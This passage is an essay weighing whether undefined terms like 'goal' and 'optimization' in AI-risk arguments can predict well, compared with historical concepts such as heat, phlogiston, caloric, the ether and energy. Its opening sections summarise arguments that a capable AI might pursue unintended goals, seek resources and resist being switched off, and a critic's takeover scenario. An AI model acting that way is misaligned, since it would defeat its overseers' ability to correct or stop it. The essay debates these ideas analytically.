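# Scientific concepts that worked before they were defined, as a precedent for reasoning about AI agency

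## The dispute and its terms

Scientists have often made progress using concepts that nobody could yet define. Geneticists mapped genes along chromosomes decades before anyone knew that genes consist of DNA, and engineers improved the steam engine while physicists still disagreed about what heat was. Some researchers cite such episodes as a precedent when critics object that arguments about dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) depend on "goal" and "optimization", which have no agreed precise definition.

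The disputed argument is that a very capable AI will pursue goals, that training does not reliably determine which goals, and that most goals conflict with human ones when a system more capable than people pursues them. *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes* (Barnett and Gillen, 2024) applies this argument to AIs that can automate large-scale scientific projects. It argues that success at something like novel science means reaching an outcome despite new and varied obstacles, so any system that succeeds can be described as "acting in order to achieve a goal". Developers shape such systems by training on their behaviour, which in Barnett and Gillen's view leaves the systems with goals that nobody intended. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. To support the claim that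 an AI's goals would conflict with human ones, writers often rely on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2012 point that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and less interference.

In the book's online supplement, under *Resources for Chapter 3*, Yudkowsky and Soares say an AI "wants" something if it behaves as though it does, by anticipating obstacles, adapting to changes and steering reliably towards certain outcomes. It doesn't need to have feelings. A rock rolling downhill doesn't qualify, but they write in *The Road to Wanting* that an object that kept changing course to avoid getting stuck in ravines would begin to qualify. This is close to the usual informal meaning of optimization, which is pushing the world towards a small set of outcomes despite disturbances. A system is goal-directed to the degree that its pursuit of some outcome explains or predicts its behaviour.

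Those definitions do not fix how small the set of outcomes must be or how many kinds of disturbance a system must overcome, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept that even a house thermostat is "wantlike" in a minimal way. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, by the research group AI Impacts, uses this vagueness to challenge the argument for catastrophic risk. Economic pressure and the dynamics of training may both favour goal-directed AI, but they need not favour the same property. Suppose customers will pay for an AI that finishes a week-long software project without supervision. Such an AI is goal-directed in a sense, but the catastrophic conclusion needs one that keeps pursuing an outcome across nearly every situation it meets, including attempts to switch it off. The customers' preferences do not guarantee that.

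Alex Turner, an AI researcher who writes as TurnTrout, has a longer list of suspect terms, including "optimization pressure", "inner goal" and "utility". He worries that people accept claims because of the connotations of these terms. "Reward" sounds like something an AI would want to get, but in training it is a signal that an algorithm uses to adjust the AI. Turner reprints old advice from the computer scientist Drew McDermott that a programmer who has named a program's main loop "understand" should rename it "G0034" and see whether anyone still believes that the program understands.

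SJ Beard takes a milder position in *Agency is not a natural kind*. Beard grants that agency is one of the most useful predictive concepts people have, alongside temperature and species, but objects to treating it as a category that exists independently of human interests and then assuming that more capable agents must approach some ideal form. The usual candidate for that form comes from expected utility theory, in which a consistent chooser acts as if it weights each outcome's value by its probability and picks the option with the highest total. Beard argues that almost any behaviour counts as maximizing something, so an observer learns very little from finding that a system fits this description.

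### The defence from precedent

Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave an early version of the reply in MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* (2013). Several AI researchers had objected to questions about human-level AI, saying the term was not well formed. Muehlhauser answered that precision usually comes late in an inquiry. One of his examples, from the physicist Milan Ćirković, is number, which mathematicians used without a proper modern definition until the axiomatic set theory of the twentieth century. Another is the self-driving car, which people have defined vaguely since the 1930s. It was unclear whether the term covered a car that followed a buried cable, or the 1995 Navlab car, which drove itself for 98.2 per cent of a trip across the United States. Engineers continued to develop such cars without anyone settling the question.

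Neither example closely matches a forecast of catastrophe. The concept of number belongs to mathematics, and self-driving cars are something engineers set out to build. People could count crashes without agreeing on which vehicles were self-driving. Muehlhauser more or less grants this in a footnote, noting that developers had exact measures of progress, such as accident rates and the share of time a car could run unassisted. He also concedes that a term is useless if it carries no information. His examples do support his modest conclusion that people need not wait for a definition of human-level AI before discussing it seriously.

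His working definition of intelligence is reasonable, but it is of limited help here because it relies on "goal" and "optimize", the words in dispute. Following the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, he takes intelligence to be the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, calls this "optimization power", and suggests dividing it by the resources used.

In *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, another part of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares draw on the history of science. They write that fire must once have seemed hopelessly mysterious, yet it burned in many places and in much the same way each time, which hinted at an underlying regularity. The same was true of the stars. They see a comparable regularity in intelligence, since brains that evolved when people were chipping handaxes could later design nuclear reactors. They cite vitalism, the doctrine that physics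 and chemistry could never account for life, as a warning against declaring a mystery permanent. AI today looks to them more like alchemy than chemistry, but they think a chemistry of AI is possible.

The thesis of this argument is that people can come to understand intelligence, which distinguishes it from the defence from precedent. Whether the informal concepts now in use already predict well is a separate question, and the examples give little support for thinking they do. Someone who correctly saw that fire must have an explanation still knew nothing about oxygen, and the alchemists had a real subject but mostly bad concepts for it. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves expect that many of the concepts people now use in AI will need refinement or replacement. They add that the book's core arguments do not depend on whether intelligence is understandable at all.

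*Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?* comes nearer to defending informal concepts. It admits that no mature formal theory of generality exists, but argues that observation still supports some conclusions. Our distant ancestors never built skyscrapers or moon rockets, so people cannot have inherited those skills and must be able to learn them. This inference is sound even though the concept is undefined, but it concerns people, whom everyone can already observe.

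A full version of the defence, stronger than anything Muehlhauser or the supplement offers, would run like this:

1. "Heat", "energy", "gene" and "life" supported sound predictions long before anyone could define them precisely.
2. So a concept can support sound predictions while it lacks a precise definition.
3. "Goal" and "optimization" resemble those older concepts in whatever made the predictions sound.
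4. So arguments that use "goal" and "optimization" can support sound predictions about advanced AI before a precise theory arrives.

The historical cases show that a concept can work before anyone defines it, and one good case would be enough to show this. That answers the complaint that an undefined word by itself makes an argument worthless. The alleged resemblance between those concepts and the ones used to describe AI agency still needs defending, especially because the predictions concern AIs far more capable than the systems on which people learned to use these words. Using a concept that far outside the cases in which people learned and checked it is stretching it, and a concept that is reliable within those cases can fail when stretched.

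### The counter-precedent

Critics cite concepts that competent scientists once found indispensable and their successors dropped. Eighteenth-century chemists explained burning by phlogiston, a substance they thought escaped from whatever burned. Many physiologists credited living things with a vital force, and nineteenth-century physicists thought that an ether filled space and carried light waves. Each was a posit, something a theory assumes to exist to explain what people observe. The philosopher Larry Laudan published a well-known list of such failures in 1981. The chemists who relied on phlogiston could not tell from its usefulness that it would fail. The critics say that people who find "optimization" indispensable today are in no better position to conclude that the word refers to anything real or that it will still work for machines nobody has built.

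This argument has the same weakness as the defence. The list of failures shows that feeling unable to do without a concept is poor evidence for that concept, but it does not show whether "optimization" is more like phlogiston than like heat.

A forum user with the pen name XiXiDu drew the comparison directly in *The Futility of Intelligence* (2012), a post about the word "intelligence" in arguments about AI risk. He proposed taking a forecast that an AI will use "its superhuman intelligence" to invent nanotechnology and so take over the world, deleting the reference to intelligence, and checking whether the forecast had lost any content. XiXiDu thought it had lost none. The blogger Scott Alexander, then writing as Yvain, replied that "intelligent" is informative in the same way as "fast". Saying that General Lee won his battles because he was intelligent means that he didn't win by luck,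 numbers or better weapons.

Another commenter asked how anyone would tell an intelligent general from a lucky one. Among equally good generals who each fight four even battles, one in sixteen will win all four by chance. How strongly four victories suggest brilliance therefore depends on how common brilliance is. If brilliant generals always win, a general who wins all four battles has a 94 per cent chance of being brilliant when half of all generals are, but only about a 14 per cent chance when one in a hundred is. "Intelligent" does rule things out, as Alexander said, but anyone using the word needs evidence of intelligence besides the victories it is supposed to explain.

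In *Reply to Yvain on 'The Futility of Intelligence'*, XiXiDu conceded that the word "intelligence" has some explanatory power but maintained that nobody can use it to estimate how large or how probable an AI's advantage would be. This objection, that the word provides no measure, is better than his original one, that the word is empty. Other critics ask for tests. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* argues that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* contains no theory that data could refute. The AI researcher Richard Ngo had already pressed Yudkowsky in 2021 for advance predictions, meaning predictions made before the outcome is known that common sense does not already imply.

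Both sides of the dispute cite vitalism as a mistake, but they find different faults in it. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) treat it as a false claim that science cannot explain something. The critics treat it as an empty explanation, because "vital force" would explain a hand lying still as well as it explains a hand moving. This is awkward for the defenders, since Yudkowsky himself made the charge of emptiness in *Mysterious Answers to Mysterious Questions* (2007), noting that a vitalist who did not already know whether a hand generates or absorbs heat could not have predicted it. XiXiDu's post borrows phrases from that essay to make the same charge against "intelligence". The two faults are independent, so a researcher may be quite sure that science will one day explain intelligence and still use "optimization" in a way that would fit anything an AI did.

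### What can happen to an informal concept

A pre-theoretic concept is one that people use before anyone has a precise theory of what it refers to. "Heat" was one in 1750, and "optimization" is one in this debate. Formalization replaces an informal concept with one defined by equations, axioms or an exact procedure. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called this kind of replacement explication, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its entry on him, lists his four criteria for doing it well, all of them matters of degree. The new concept should be more exact than the old one, similar enough to serve the old one's intended uses, and more fruitful, for instance in letting people state laws. Simplicity comes last and is used only to choose between candidates that do equally well on the other three.

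In Carnap's standard illustration, "warm" only sorts things into warm and not warm, and "warmer than" puts them in order. "Has a temperature of 25 degrees centigrade" assigns a number, which is needed to state a law about how gases expand.

A new concept can be less similar to the one it replaces if it is more fruitful. Ordinary speakers once called whales fish, but zoologists excluded them because the narrower category was more useful in biology. The inference from "fish" to "has gills" fails for whales under the old usage but not under the new one, which doesn't count them as fish. Peter Strawson, a philosopher of ordinary language, objected that replacing a concept in this way changes the subject without solving the original problem. Carnap answered that the original problem often came from the old concept's vagueness. Whoever was right about philosophy, Strawson's objection matters for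 arguments about AI. An exact theory of goals would not make an older argument about goals exact, because someone would still have to restate each step in the new terms and check that it holds.

When a precise theory arrives, an informal concept can be kept, corrected, dropped or split. Mathematicians kept number when they defined it in set theory, and ordinary sums came out as before. Zoologists corrected "fish", and scientists dropped phlogiston. Carnap split "confirmation". When scientists say that evidence E confirms a hypothesis H, they may mean that E makes H probable, so that P(H | E) exceeds some threshold, or only that E raises its probability, so that P(H | E) > P(H). A test result that raises the probability of a rare disease from 1 to 10 per cent confirms the diagnosis only in the second sense. The philosopher Carl Hempel had shown that several plausible assumptions about confirmation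 together imply that every statement confirms every other, and Carnap traced this absurd result to a mixture of the two meanings. AI Impacts' complaint about goal-directedness is in effect a suspicion that this concept will split too.

People who study the theory of agency disagree about what to expect from it. The post that opened the forum debate *We are confused about agency* likens agency to biological life, which has some general principles and a great variety of mechanisms. Its writer is about 65 per cent confident that "confused" is the wrong description of the field. One reply compares the present state of knowledge with biology before Darwin. Another compares it with physics before Einstein, when equations containing "space" and "time" gave accurate predictions even though the concepts still needed major revision.

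### Four tests

The historical cases suggest four questions to put to a concept that lacks a precise definition.

1. What does it rule out, that is, which observations would count against a claim that uses it?
2. Can anyone measure it, at least well enough for different observers to agree on more and less?
3. Which part of the argument does the predicting, and would the predictions survive if the disputed concept came out?
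4. Does it name a role or a hidden cause?

A role concept picks out whatever does a certain job and leaves open what that thing is. "Engine" is a role concept. As Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, a rocket engine, an electric motor and a hamster's muscles have very little in common inside, but all of them turn some other form of energy into motion. They define intelligence in the same way, by the work it does. A cause concept, such as "phlogiston", posits a particular hidden substance or force, and it fails if that substance or force does not exist. Role concepts are safer for that reason, but they don't describe how the thing works inside. Goal-directedness, as a description of behaviour, is a role concept. Consequentialism here is a claim about mechanism, that a mind chooses actions by their predicted outcomes. Inferring consequentialism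 from goal-directed behaviour therefore requires further evidence.

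## Choosing the historical cases fairly

Defenders and critics of "goal" and "optimization" both picked their historical examples already knowing whether each concept had succeeded, which makes both lists more persuasive than they should be. Some informal concepts succeeded and others failed, so either side can find examples that support its view.

How successful the concept of heat looks depends on whether caloric is counted as part of its history. In the late eighteenth century Antoine Lavoisier, Pierre-Simon Laplace and many others explained heat by caloric, a weightless fluid that flowed from hot bodies to cold ones. Later physicists dropped the fluid and kept the word "heat". "Heat" is therefore now listed among the concepts that worked before anyone could define them and "caloric" among the mistakes, although for decades the same people used both words to describe the same experiments.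 A fair record of "heat" would include the years when caloric was used to explain it. "Goal" may one day have a similar record, since people can't yet tell which of their beliefs about goals belong to the concept and which to a mistaken theory of it.

### Laudan's list and the pessimistic induction

The best-known collection of failures comes from Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*. His target was scientific realism, the view that successful theories are at least approximately true and that the things they describe exist. Realists argued that the success of science would otherwise be a miracle. Laudan answered with twelve theories that had been successful in their day, though their central terms, as far as anyone can now tell, referred to nothing:

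- the crystalline spheres of ancient and medieval astronomers
- the four humours in medicine
- electrical effluvia, used to explain static electricity
- catastrophist geology, which included a worldwide flood
- phlogiston
- caloric
- the vibratory theory of heat
- vital forces in physiology
- the electromagnetic ether
- the optical ether
- circular inertia
- spontaneous generation

Two of the twelve theories on Laudan's list are rival theories of heat. Laudan counts both as failures, while the defenders of informal concepts count the concept of heat as a success.

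The ether is Laudan's most impressive case. Augustin Fresnel's ether theory of light led to an unexpected prediction, later confirmed by experiment, that a bright spot would appear at the centre of a circular disc's shadow. Laudan recalls James Clerk Maxwell's remark that the ether was better confirmed than any other theoretical entity in physics. Atomic theories of the same period did far worse, although atoms exist. A physicist in 1840 who judged by results would have favoured the ether over the atom. This should worry both sides of the dispute over AI agency, because a concept can be useful for a time without referring to anything real, and a concept that does refer to something real can be less useful.

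Laudan guessed that for every highly successful past theory whose terms refer to real things, one could find half a dozen once-successful theories whose terms mostly don't. Philosophers used records like this to build the pessimistic induction, the argument that our own successful theories will probably turn out to be false because most successful past theories did. But we call the old theories false only because we trust the new ones. Ruhmkorff's *Global and Local Pessimistic Meta-Inductions* (2014) sets out a version that avoids this problem. It starts by assuming that most current theories are true. Most past theories must then be false, because they differ significantly from current ones. But a record of mostly false theories is inductive evidence that current theories are false too, so the assumption undermines itself.

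The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* lists several weaknesses in the induction. Nobody knows where the ratio of six to one comes from or how to count theories. (The encyclopedia's copy of Laudan's list has thirteen entries because it includes a gravitational ether, and any ratio depends on whether the ether counts as one failure or three.) The conclusion also leaves out the evidence for particular theories, as if general relativity were no better supported than the crystalline spheres.

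Peter Lewis raised a subtler objection in 2001, which the encyclopedia illustrates with numbers. Suppose that only one theory in 50 is true, that every true theory succeeds, and that 5 per cent of false theories also succeed. Out of 1,000 theories, 20 are true and successful and 49 are false and successful. A successful theory then has only about a 29 per cent chance of being true, but success is still strong evidence because it raises that chance from 2 per cent. Usefulness can therefore be a good sign for a concept even if a long list of useful concepts failed.

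The realist William Newton-Smith used the defence from precedent in this debate. He admitted that nobody had a satisfactory analysis of "approximately true", but pointed out that scientists had found many concepts useful long before anyone analysed them. Laudan accepted the history but rejected the comparison. He thought "approximately true" was too unclear for anyone to work out whether approximately true theories would succeed, which the realists' argument depended on. He could object to this without demanding a rigorous definition. The same objection to "goal" would be that it is too unclear for anyone to work out whether the catastrophic conclusion follows from a system's having goals. This is a better objection than the pessimistic induction because it doesn't depend on counting historical cases.

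### Alternatives nobody has thought of

The philosopher of science Kyle Stanford based a different argument on scientists' limited imagination. *The Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* presents it as a "New Induction" over the history of science. Stanford concedes that our best theories are better confirmed than any rivals people have conceived of, but argues that the same was true of earlier theories. The evidence available to followers of Aristotle, then Descartes, then Newton supported later theories of motion just as well as their own, but nobody had conceived of those later theories yet. Stanford finds this pattern in nearly every field, so he thinks our own theories probably have well-confirmed alternatives that nobody has conceived of either. *Thinning the Jungle of “Unconceived Alternatives”* (2025) stresses that the induction runs from all domains and periods of past science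 to present and future science.

Stanford's evidence is eight sequences of theories. One runs from phlogiston to Lavoisier's oxygen chemistry and on to atomic chemistry. Another runs from Charles Darwin's theory of inheritance, pangenesis, through August Weismann's germ plasm to Mendelian and then molecular genetics. The philosopher Moti Mizrahi, in *Historical Inductions*, objects that Stanford chose these episodes by hand, so they can't show what is typical. Mizrahi also thinks they fit an optimistic reading as well as a pessimistic one. That seems right, since in every episode somebody eventually conceived of the better theory.

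Even so, Stanford's argument is more useful than Laudan's for thinking about AI agency, because it gives us reason to distrust a particular kind of inference. Someone may conclude that an AI which overcomes varied obstacles must choose its actions by their predicted outcomes, because no other mechanism could produce such behaviour. If they believe this only because they can't think of another mechanism, the history of science is a reason for caution. It isn't a reason for reassurance, since a mechanism nobody has conceived of might make advanced AI either safer or more dangerous than the usual argument implies.

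### Counting instead of listing

Random sampling is the natural remedy for hand-picked lists. Mizrahi (2013), in *The pessimistic induction*, collected 124 instances of the word "theory" from several sources and drew 40 at random. He classed 72 per cent of them as accepted, 15 per cent as abandoned and 12 per cent as debated.

Mizrahi made a second attempt in 2016, in *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories*. He searched two Oxford dictionaries, one of chemistry and one of physics, and a companion to the history of modern science for the terms "theory", "entity" and "posit". The search produced 1,046 entries, from which he again drew 40 at random. He sorted these himself by the standards of current science, counting a posit as accepted if scientists had not abandoned it and did not now regard it as non-existent. He classed 32 as accepted, 5 as debated and 3 as abandoned: the ether,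 absolute space and epigenesis.

Eighty per cent is far above the one in seven that Laudan's guess implies. But the sources lean heavily towards concepts that survived. A dictionary of chemistry exists to explain the words chemists use now. Mizrahi rightly notes that the dictionaries have entries for discarded ideas such as caloric and phlogiston, but an editor has little reason to include every failed theory of the eighteenth century. His searches of recent journals are even more skewed this way. In 50 results from life-science articles that used "posit" or a variant, he found 32 current posits, and in 50 from physics he found 42, including energy. He compares these totals with Laudan's twelve failures, but all the articles date from 1982 or later, so they mostly show what recent scientists believe in.

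It is also hard to sort concepts into those that survived and those that were abandoned. Epigenesis, the view that an embryo's parts form gradually instead of existing from the start, is one of Mizrahi's three abandoned posits, but in Stanford's list of transitions it is the view that prevailed. The multiverse is "debated" in the dictionary sample and "current" in the physics search. Reclassifying an entry or two would hardly change the totals, but if one philosopher working with modern dictionaries has trouble deciding what counts as abandoned, we shouldn't expect a precise survival rate for concepts.

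Other philosophers object that Laudan's examples are old. Ludwig Fahrbach used publication data to argue that the amount of scientific work has doubled every 15 to 20 years, so Laudan's theories come from the period that produced the first 5 per cent of it, and that most theories from the past 50 to 80 years are still accepted. Brad Wray replied that someone in 1950 could have said the same about the theories of the previous 60 years, and someone in 1890 about the 60 years before that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mostly accepts Fahrbach's conclusion but bases it on the quality of the evidence for each theory. On that view, being recent is no reason to expect the concept of "optimization" to last. It would need evidence of the kind that supports modern physics or genetics.

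*A Confrontation of Convergent Realism* (Peter Vickers, 2013) took the opposite approach to Mizrahi's and looked for stronger counterexamples to realism. It admitted a case only if a theory later rejected as significantly false had successfully predicted something new. That standard excludes most of Laudan's twelve cases, because realists no longer treat explanatory success alone as a sign of truth. Vickers nevertheless assembled twenty cases. They include Fresnel's bright spot and caloric theory, which was used to predict the speed of sound in air, among other things. Joseph Priestley used phlogiston theory to predict, correctly, that heating a calx (the powdery residue of a burnt metal) in "inflammable air" would turn it back into metal. Another case is Johann Friedrich Meckel, who believed that a vital force directed the growth of embryos. He predicted in 1811 that human embryos would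 turn out to have gill slits, and observers found them in the late 1820s.

Vickers was looking for theories that failed, so his catalogue of twenty shows that a theory can make a successful prediction and still fail, but not how often this happens. He doesn't treat every prediction as equally impressive. For example, Immanuel Velikovsky deduced from ancient myths that Venus had recently shot out of Jupiter and must still be hot. Venus is hot, but any temperature above about 50 degrees would have counted as a success. For the more impressive cases, many realists reply that the parts of the theory that produced the prediction were roughly true.

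### What became of eight concepts

People in the AI dispute argue about concepts, while Laudan, Mizrahi and Vickers mostly count theories. A concept can survive even when a theory about it is false. John Dalton said many false things about atoms, and chemists still believe in atoms. The concepts that come up most often in the AI dispute fared as follows.

| Concept | Outcome | What happened |
|---|---|---|
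| Heat | Split | Physicists separated temperature, the energy inside a body, and the energy that passes between bodies because one is hotter |
| Energy | Corrected | Relativity added the energy that a body has at rest because of its mass |
| Gene | Split | Biologists came to use the word for several different things |
| Life | Kept | Biologists still use the concept, without an agreed definition |
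| Caloric | Dropped | Physicists stopped treating heat as a fluid |
| Phlogiston | Dropped | Chemists explained burning by combination with oxygen |
| Vital force | Dropped | Physiologists explained living processes by ordinary physics and chemistry |
| Ether | Dropped | Physicists came to describe light as a wave that needs no medium |

The even score is uninformative because people in the dispute chose the entries. "Life" is also a weaker success than the other three, because biologists have kept the concept partly for lack of a precise theory that could test it.

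The four failures were all theories of things that we still think exist: caloric was a theory of heat, vital force of life, phlogiston of burning and the ether of light. We can move all four into the "corrected" row by treating heat and caloric as one concept with a bad early theory, and doing the same for the other three. The record can look much worse if we instead count every theory of heat separately. Both ways of counting are legitimate, but the first measures whether concepts survive and the second whether particular theories do. People will almost certainly keep talking about goals, as they have kept talking about heat. But the argument that advanced AI is dangerous depends on particular beliefs about how goals arise and how they behave in very capable systems, and those beliefs could be abandoned, as caloric was, even if the word "goal" survives.

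### How much a resemblance is worth

Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows when a concept's resemblance to past successes counts as evidence that it will survive. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 40 of 100 informal concepts survive, meaning that scientists eventually keep, correct or split them, and that scientists drop the other 60. Before we learn anything else about one of these concepts, its chance of surviving is 40 per cent.

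Now suppose that specialists found the concept hard to do without, and that this was true of 90 per cent of survivors and 60 per cent of failures. That describes 36 survivors (90 per cent of 40) and 36 failures (60 per cent of 60). The concept's chance of surviving rises only to 50 per cent:

P(survives | feature) = (0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.36 / 0.72 = 0.50

Suppose instead that in 80 per cent of survivors and 20 per cent of failures, people who disagreed about what the concept referred to could still agree on how to measure it. Then 32 survivors and 12 failures have this feature, and the chance that a concept with the feature is a survivor rises to 32 in 44, or about 73 per cent.

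Someone who studied only the survivors would rank these two features the wrong way round, because 90 per cent of survivors are hard to do without and only 80 per cent have the other feature. Seeing that being hard to do without is the weaker evidence requires looking at the failures too, and a list consisting of heat, energy, gene and life leaves those out. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of a feature's rate among survivors to its rate among failures, which is 1.5 for being hard to do without and 4 for the other feature.

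The absence of a feature is also evidence. Of the concepts that specialists could easily do without, 4 survived and 24 failed. Of those with no agreed way to measure them, 8 survived and 48 failed. In both groups, the chance of survival falls to about 14 per cent. Lacking a feature can therefore hurt a concept's chance of survival even when having it barely helps.

People who accept different historical counts will start with different estimates. The next table changes only this starting estimate and keeps the invented rates for the two features. The first row uses Laudan's guess of six failures for each success, and the last uses the 80 per cent of posits that Mizrahi classed as accepted, though neither figure measures how often informal concepts survive.

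| Starting chance of survival | If specialists find it hard to do without | If rivals agree on how to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| 14% (Laudan's guess) | 20% | 40% |
| 40% (invented) | 50% | 73% |
| 80% (Mizrahi's sample) | 86% | 94% |

The starting point matters a lot, and the history of science doesn't settle it. But in every row the second feature moves the estimate further, so people who disagree about the general record can still agree that they should look for features that were rare among the failures.

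Many of the arguments for "optimization" are of the weaker kind. The concept brings many observations under one description, and those who use it find it hard to reason without it. Chemists could have said the same about phlogiston. Successful advance predictions are probably better evidence, since most of Laudan's twelve theories seem to have had none, though Vickers's twenty cases show that they are no guarantee. A prediction also counts for more if it was surprising. In *Contemporary Scientific Realism and the 1811 Gill Slit Prediction*, Vickers uses Bayes's theorem to examine Meckel's success. Meckel already knew that the human heart closely resembles a fish's at one stage of its development, and that tadpoles have gills. Someone with a little imagination could have guessed at gill slits from those facts without believing in vital forces, so the prediction supports the theory less strongly.

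The four tests are worth applying only if dropped concepts tended to do badly on them. Checking this risks repeating the original mistake, because anyone who already knows which concepts failed can find some feature that the failures lacked. Using only tests that a chemist could have applied to phlogiston in 1770, before the concept was dropped, partly guards against this.

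## What did the concept rule out? Energy and vital force

The first of the four tests is whether people who used a concept before it had a precise theory could name something specific that would never happen, and whether they were right. Energy passes this test. Long before physicists defined energy, many of them held that no machine could keep doing work without a supply of power from outside, and nobody has built such a machine since. Vital force fails because the one thing its supporters clearly used it to rule out turned out to be possible, and the versions of the idea that survived longest ruled out nothing.

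### Stevin's loop of spheres

In 1586 Simon Stevin, a Flemish engineer and mathematician, used the assumption that perpetual motion is impossible to work out how heavy a weight must be to hold another weight still on a slope. Students now solve this by splitting a force into components, but Stevin was the first to derive the rule for doing that, according to MathPages' *Wonder En Is Gheen Wonder*. The proof Stevin gave in *Inclined plane* uses a string of fourteen equal spheres and a triangle with one sloping side twice as long as the other.

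A triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 5 metres makes the argument easier to follow. It stands on its 4-metre side, so the 3-metre side is vertical and the 5-metre side is a smooth slope. A closed loop of identical spheres, spaced one metre apart, hangs around the triangle.

1. Five spheres lie on the slope and three hang beside the vertical side. The others hang below the base in a symmetrical curve, so they pull equally on both ends and cannot turn the loop.
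2. Suppose the five spheres on the slope pull harder than the three. The loop starts to slide down the slope.
3. After one metre, every sphere has taken the place of the one ahead of it. Five spheres lie on the slope again and three hang beside the vertical side, so the loop has the same reason to move as before, and it goes on moving for ever.
4. That is impossible, so the five do not pull harder. By the same reasoning the three do not pull harder either, and the two groups must balance.
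5. Three hanging spheres therefore hold five on the slope. A 3-kilogram weight hanging from a pulley at the top will hold a 5-kilogram load, and in general the weight needed is the load times the height of the slope divided by its length.

A modern physicist gets the same answer from energy. If the 3-kilogram weight drops 5 metres, it pulls the 5-kilogram load up the whole slope and so raises it 3 metres. Weight times height is 15 in both cases, so no work is gained. Stevin had no such quantity to calculate, but the ban excluded every answer except 3 kilograms, and anyone with a ramp and some weights could check it. He also considered a slope with no height, and concluded that moving a wagon on level ground takes only the force needed to overcome resistance from the air, the axles and the road.

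The proof has a gap, as the physicist Ernst Mach noted in *On the Principle of the Conservation of Energy* (1894). Without friction, a loop that was already moving could circle forever at a steady speed. Only speeding up by itself or continuing to move against resistance is impossible. Maarten Van Dyck, in *Causality and the Reduction to Art of Simon Stevin's Mechanics*, replies that Stevin was explicitly ruling out a motion that starts by itself. On this reading, Stevin found the moving loop absurd because heavy objects always settle somewhere. William Whewell had guessed, in *Prelude to the Epoch of Galileo*, that Stevin would have defended himself in roughly this way.

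So it is a little generous to credit the concept of energy with Stevin's result. Max Planck, in *The principle of the conservation of energy* (1887, English translation 2024), held that the concept is older than the word, which physicists took from Thomas Young's lectures of 1807. But he complained of a fashion for finding energy conservation in older writers who had no idea where their remarks could lead. Stevin had a rule about what heavy bodies cannot do. Physicists later built the concept of energy around that rule by identifying a quantity that explained it, and Planck thought the concept gets its meaning in physics only from the principle that this quantity is conserved.

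Mach traces the same rule through several other problems. Stevin applied it to still water. If one portion sank, the water that replaced it would sink for the same reason, and the flow would never stop. He derived the laws of hydrostatics from this. Galileo assumed that a falling body gains just enough speed to climb back to the height it fell from. To support this, he described a lead ball swinging on a thread. A nail in the wall catches the thread and forces the ball into a tighter arc, but the ball still rises almost to its starting height.

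Christiaan Huygens extended Galileo's assumption to several weights joined together, assuming that their common centre of gravity cannot rise above its starting height. From this he worked out how fast solid objects swing. For example, a uniform rod hanging from one end keeps time with a small ball on a thread two-thirds as long. Huygens remarked that people trying to build perpetual motion machines would see their mistake if they understood this principle. The mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange later called the principle precarious, and was glad that James Bernoulli had based the theory of swinging objects on the laws of the lever.

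### The Academy stops looking

Some able physicists rejected the ban on perpetual motion. In 1721 Willem 's Gravesande, professor of physics at Leiden, wrote to Isaac Newton about a wheel he had seen demonstrated in a German castle. Its maker, Johann Bessler, had published schemes for perpetual motion. *The show that never ends* (Schaffer, 1995) describes the wheel as hollow and wooden, about 12 feet across, covered in oilcloth and standing in a guarded room. Fifty years later William Kenrick printed remarks by 's Gravesande and Bernoulli on the title page of *A Lecture on the Perpetual Motion* (1771). 's Gravesande argued that perpetual motion is possible because a body can rise faster than it fell, and Bernoulli called a perpetual motion machine hard to find but by no means impossible.

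The French Royal Academy of Sciences nevertheless decided in 1775 to stop examining perpetual motion machines, some seventy years before anyone stated the conservation of energy. Jacob (2005), in *Interdire la quadrature du cercle à l'Académie*, shows that a paper on squaring the circle prompted the decision. The problem is to construct a square with exactly the area of a given circle, and the paper was the second on it from a valet of the duke of Orléans. The Academy had received more than three hundred papers on the problem since 1686, and on 3 May its members voted to examine no more. The ban also covered trisecting an angle and perpetual motion. The reasons Jacob discusses concern only the circle. One was that seventy years' experience had shown the Academy it was useless to correct people who tried to square it.

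The Academy still had a rule against perpetual motion in 1852. According to Scientific American's *Perpetual Motion*, an American consul asked about a prize the Academy had reportedly offered for discovering it. The members replied that there was no prize and that they did not consider communications on the subject.

The decision of 1775 is good evidence of what the Academy's members believed, but it does little to show that they were right, because they could not discover a working machine if they refused to examine any. The members had no proof for any of the three bans. Jacob quotes the Academy's memoirs for 1701, which admit that geometers would long ago have declared the circle problem unsolvable if they had dared to do so without a strict demonstration. In the nineteenth century, mathematicians proved that both geometrical problems are impossible with ruler and compass. Nobody can prove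 a claim about nature in that way, but nobody has built a working perpetual motion machine either.

### A rate of exchange

The old ban on getting work from nothing was only half of energy conservation. Most people who accepted it still thought that work could vanish. Mach quotes an 1847 lecture by James Joule, a Manchester brewer, on "living force", roughly what physicists now call kinetic energy. Joule thought it absurd that living force could be destroyed without anything to replace it. But by his own account, almost everyone had believed this until shortly before the lecture, so a sense of absurdity was not a reliable guide.

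In the 1840s Joule and two German doctors, Robert Mayer and Hermann Helmholtz, argued that motion that seems lost turns into heat, always in the same proportion. The argument in Helmholtz's *On the Conservation of Force* (1847) can start from either the impossibility of perpetual motion or the assumption that all natural processes come down to forces of attraction and repulsion between particles.

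Mayer calculated the rate from existing data on the heating of gases. Joule measured it in several ways. In his best-known experiment, falling weights turned paddles in a vessel of water, and he recorded how much the water warmed. By 1850 he had found that 772 foot-pounds of work would warm a pound of water by one degree Fahrenheit. The modern figure is about 778. The next table gives the main results as the height from which water would have to fall to warm by one degree Celsius if all the work of its fall turned into heat.

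| Result | Height of fall | Difference from modern figure |
|---|---|---|
| Mayer, 1842 | 365 metres | 15% too low |
| Joule, 1843 | 460 metres | 8% too high |
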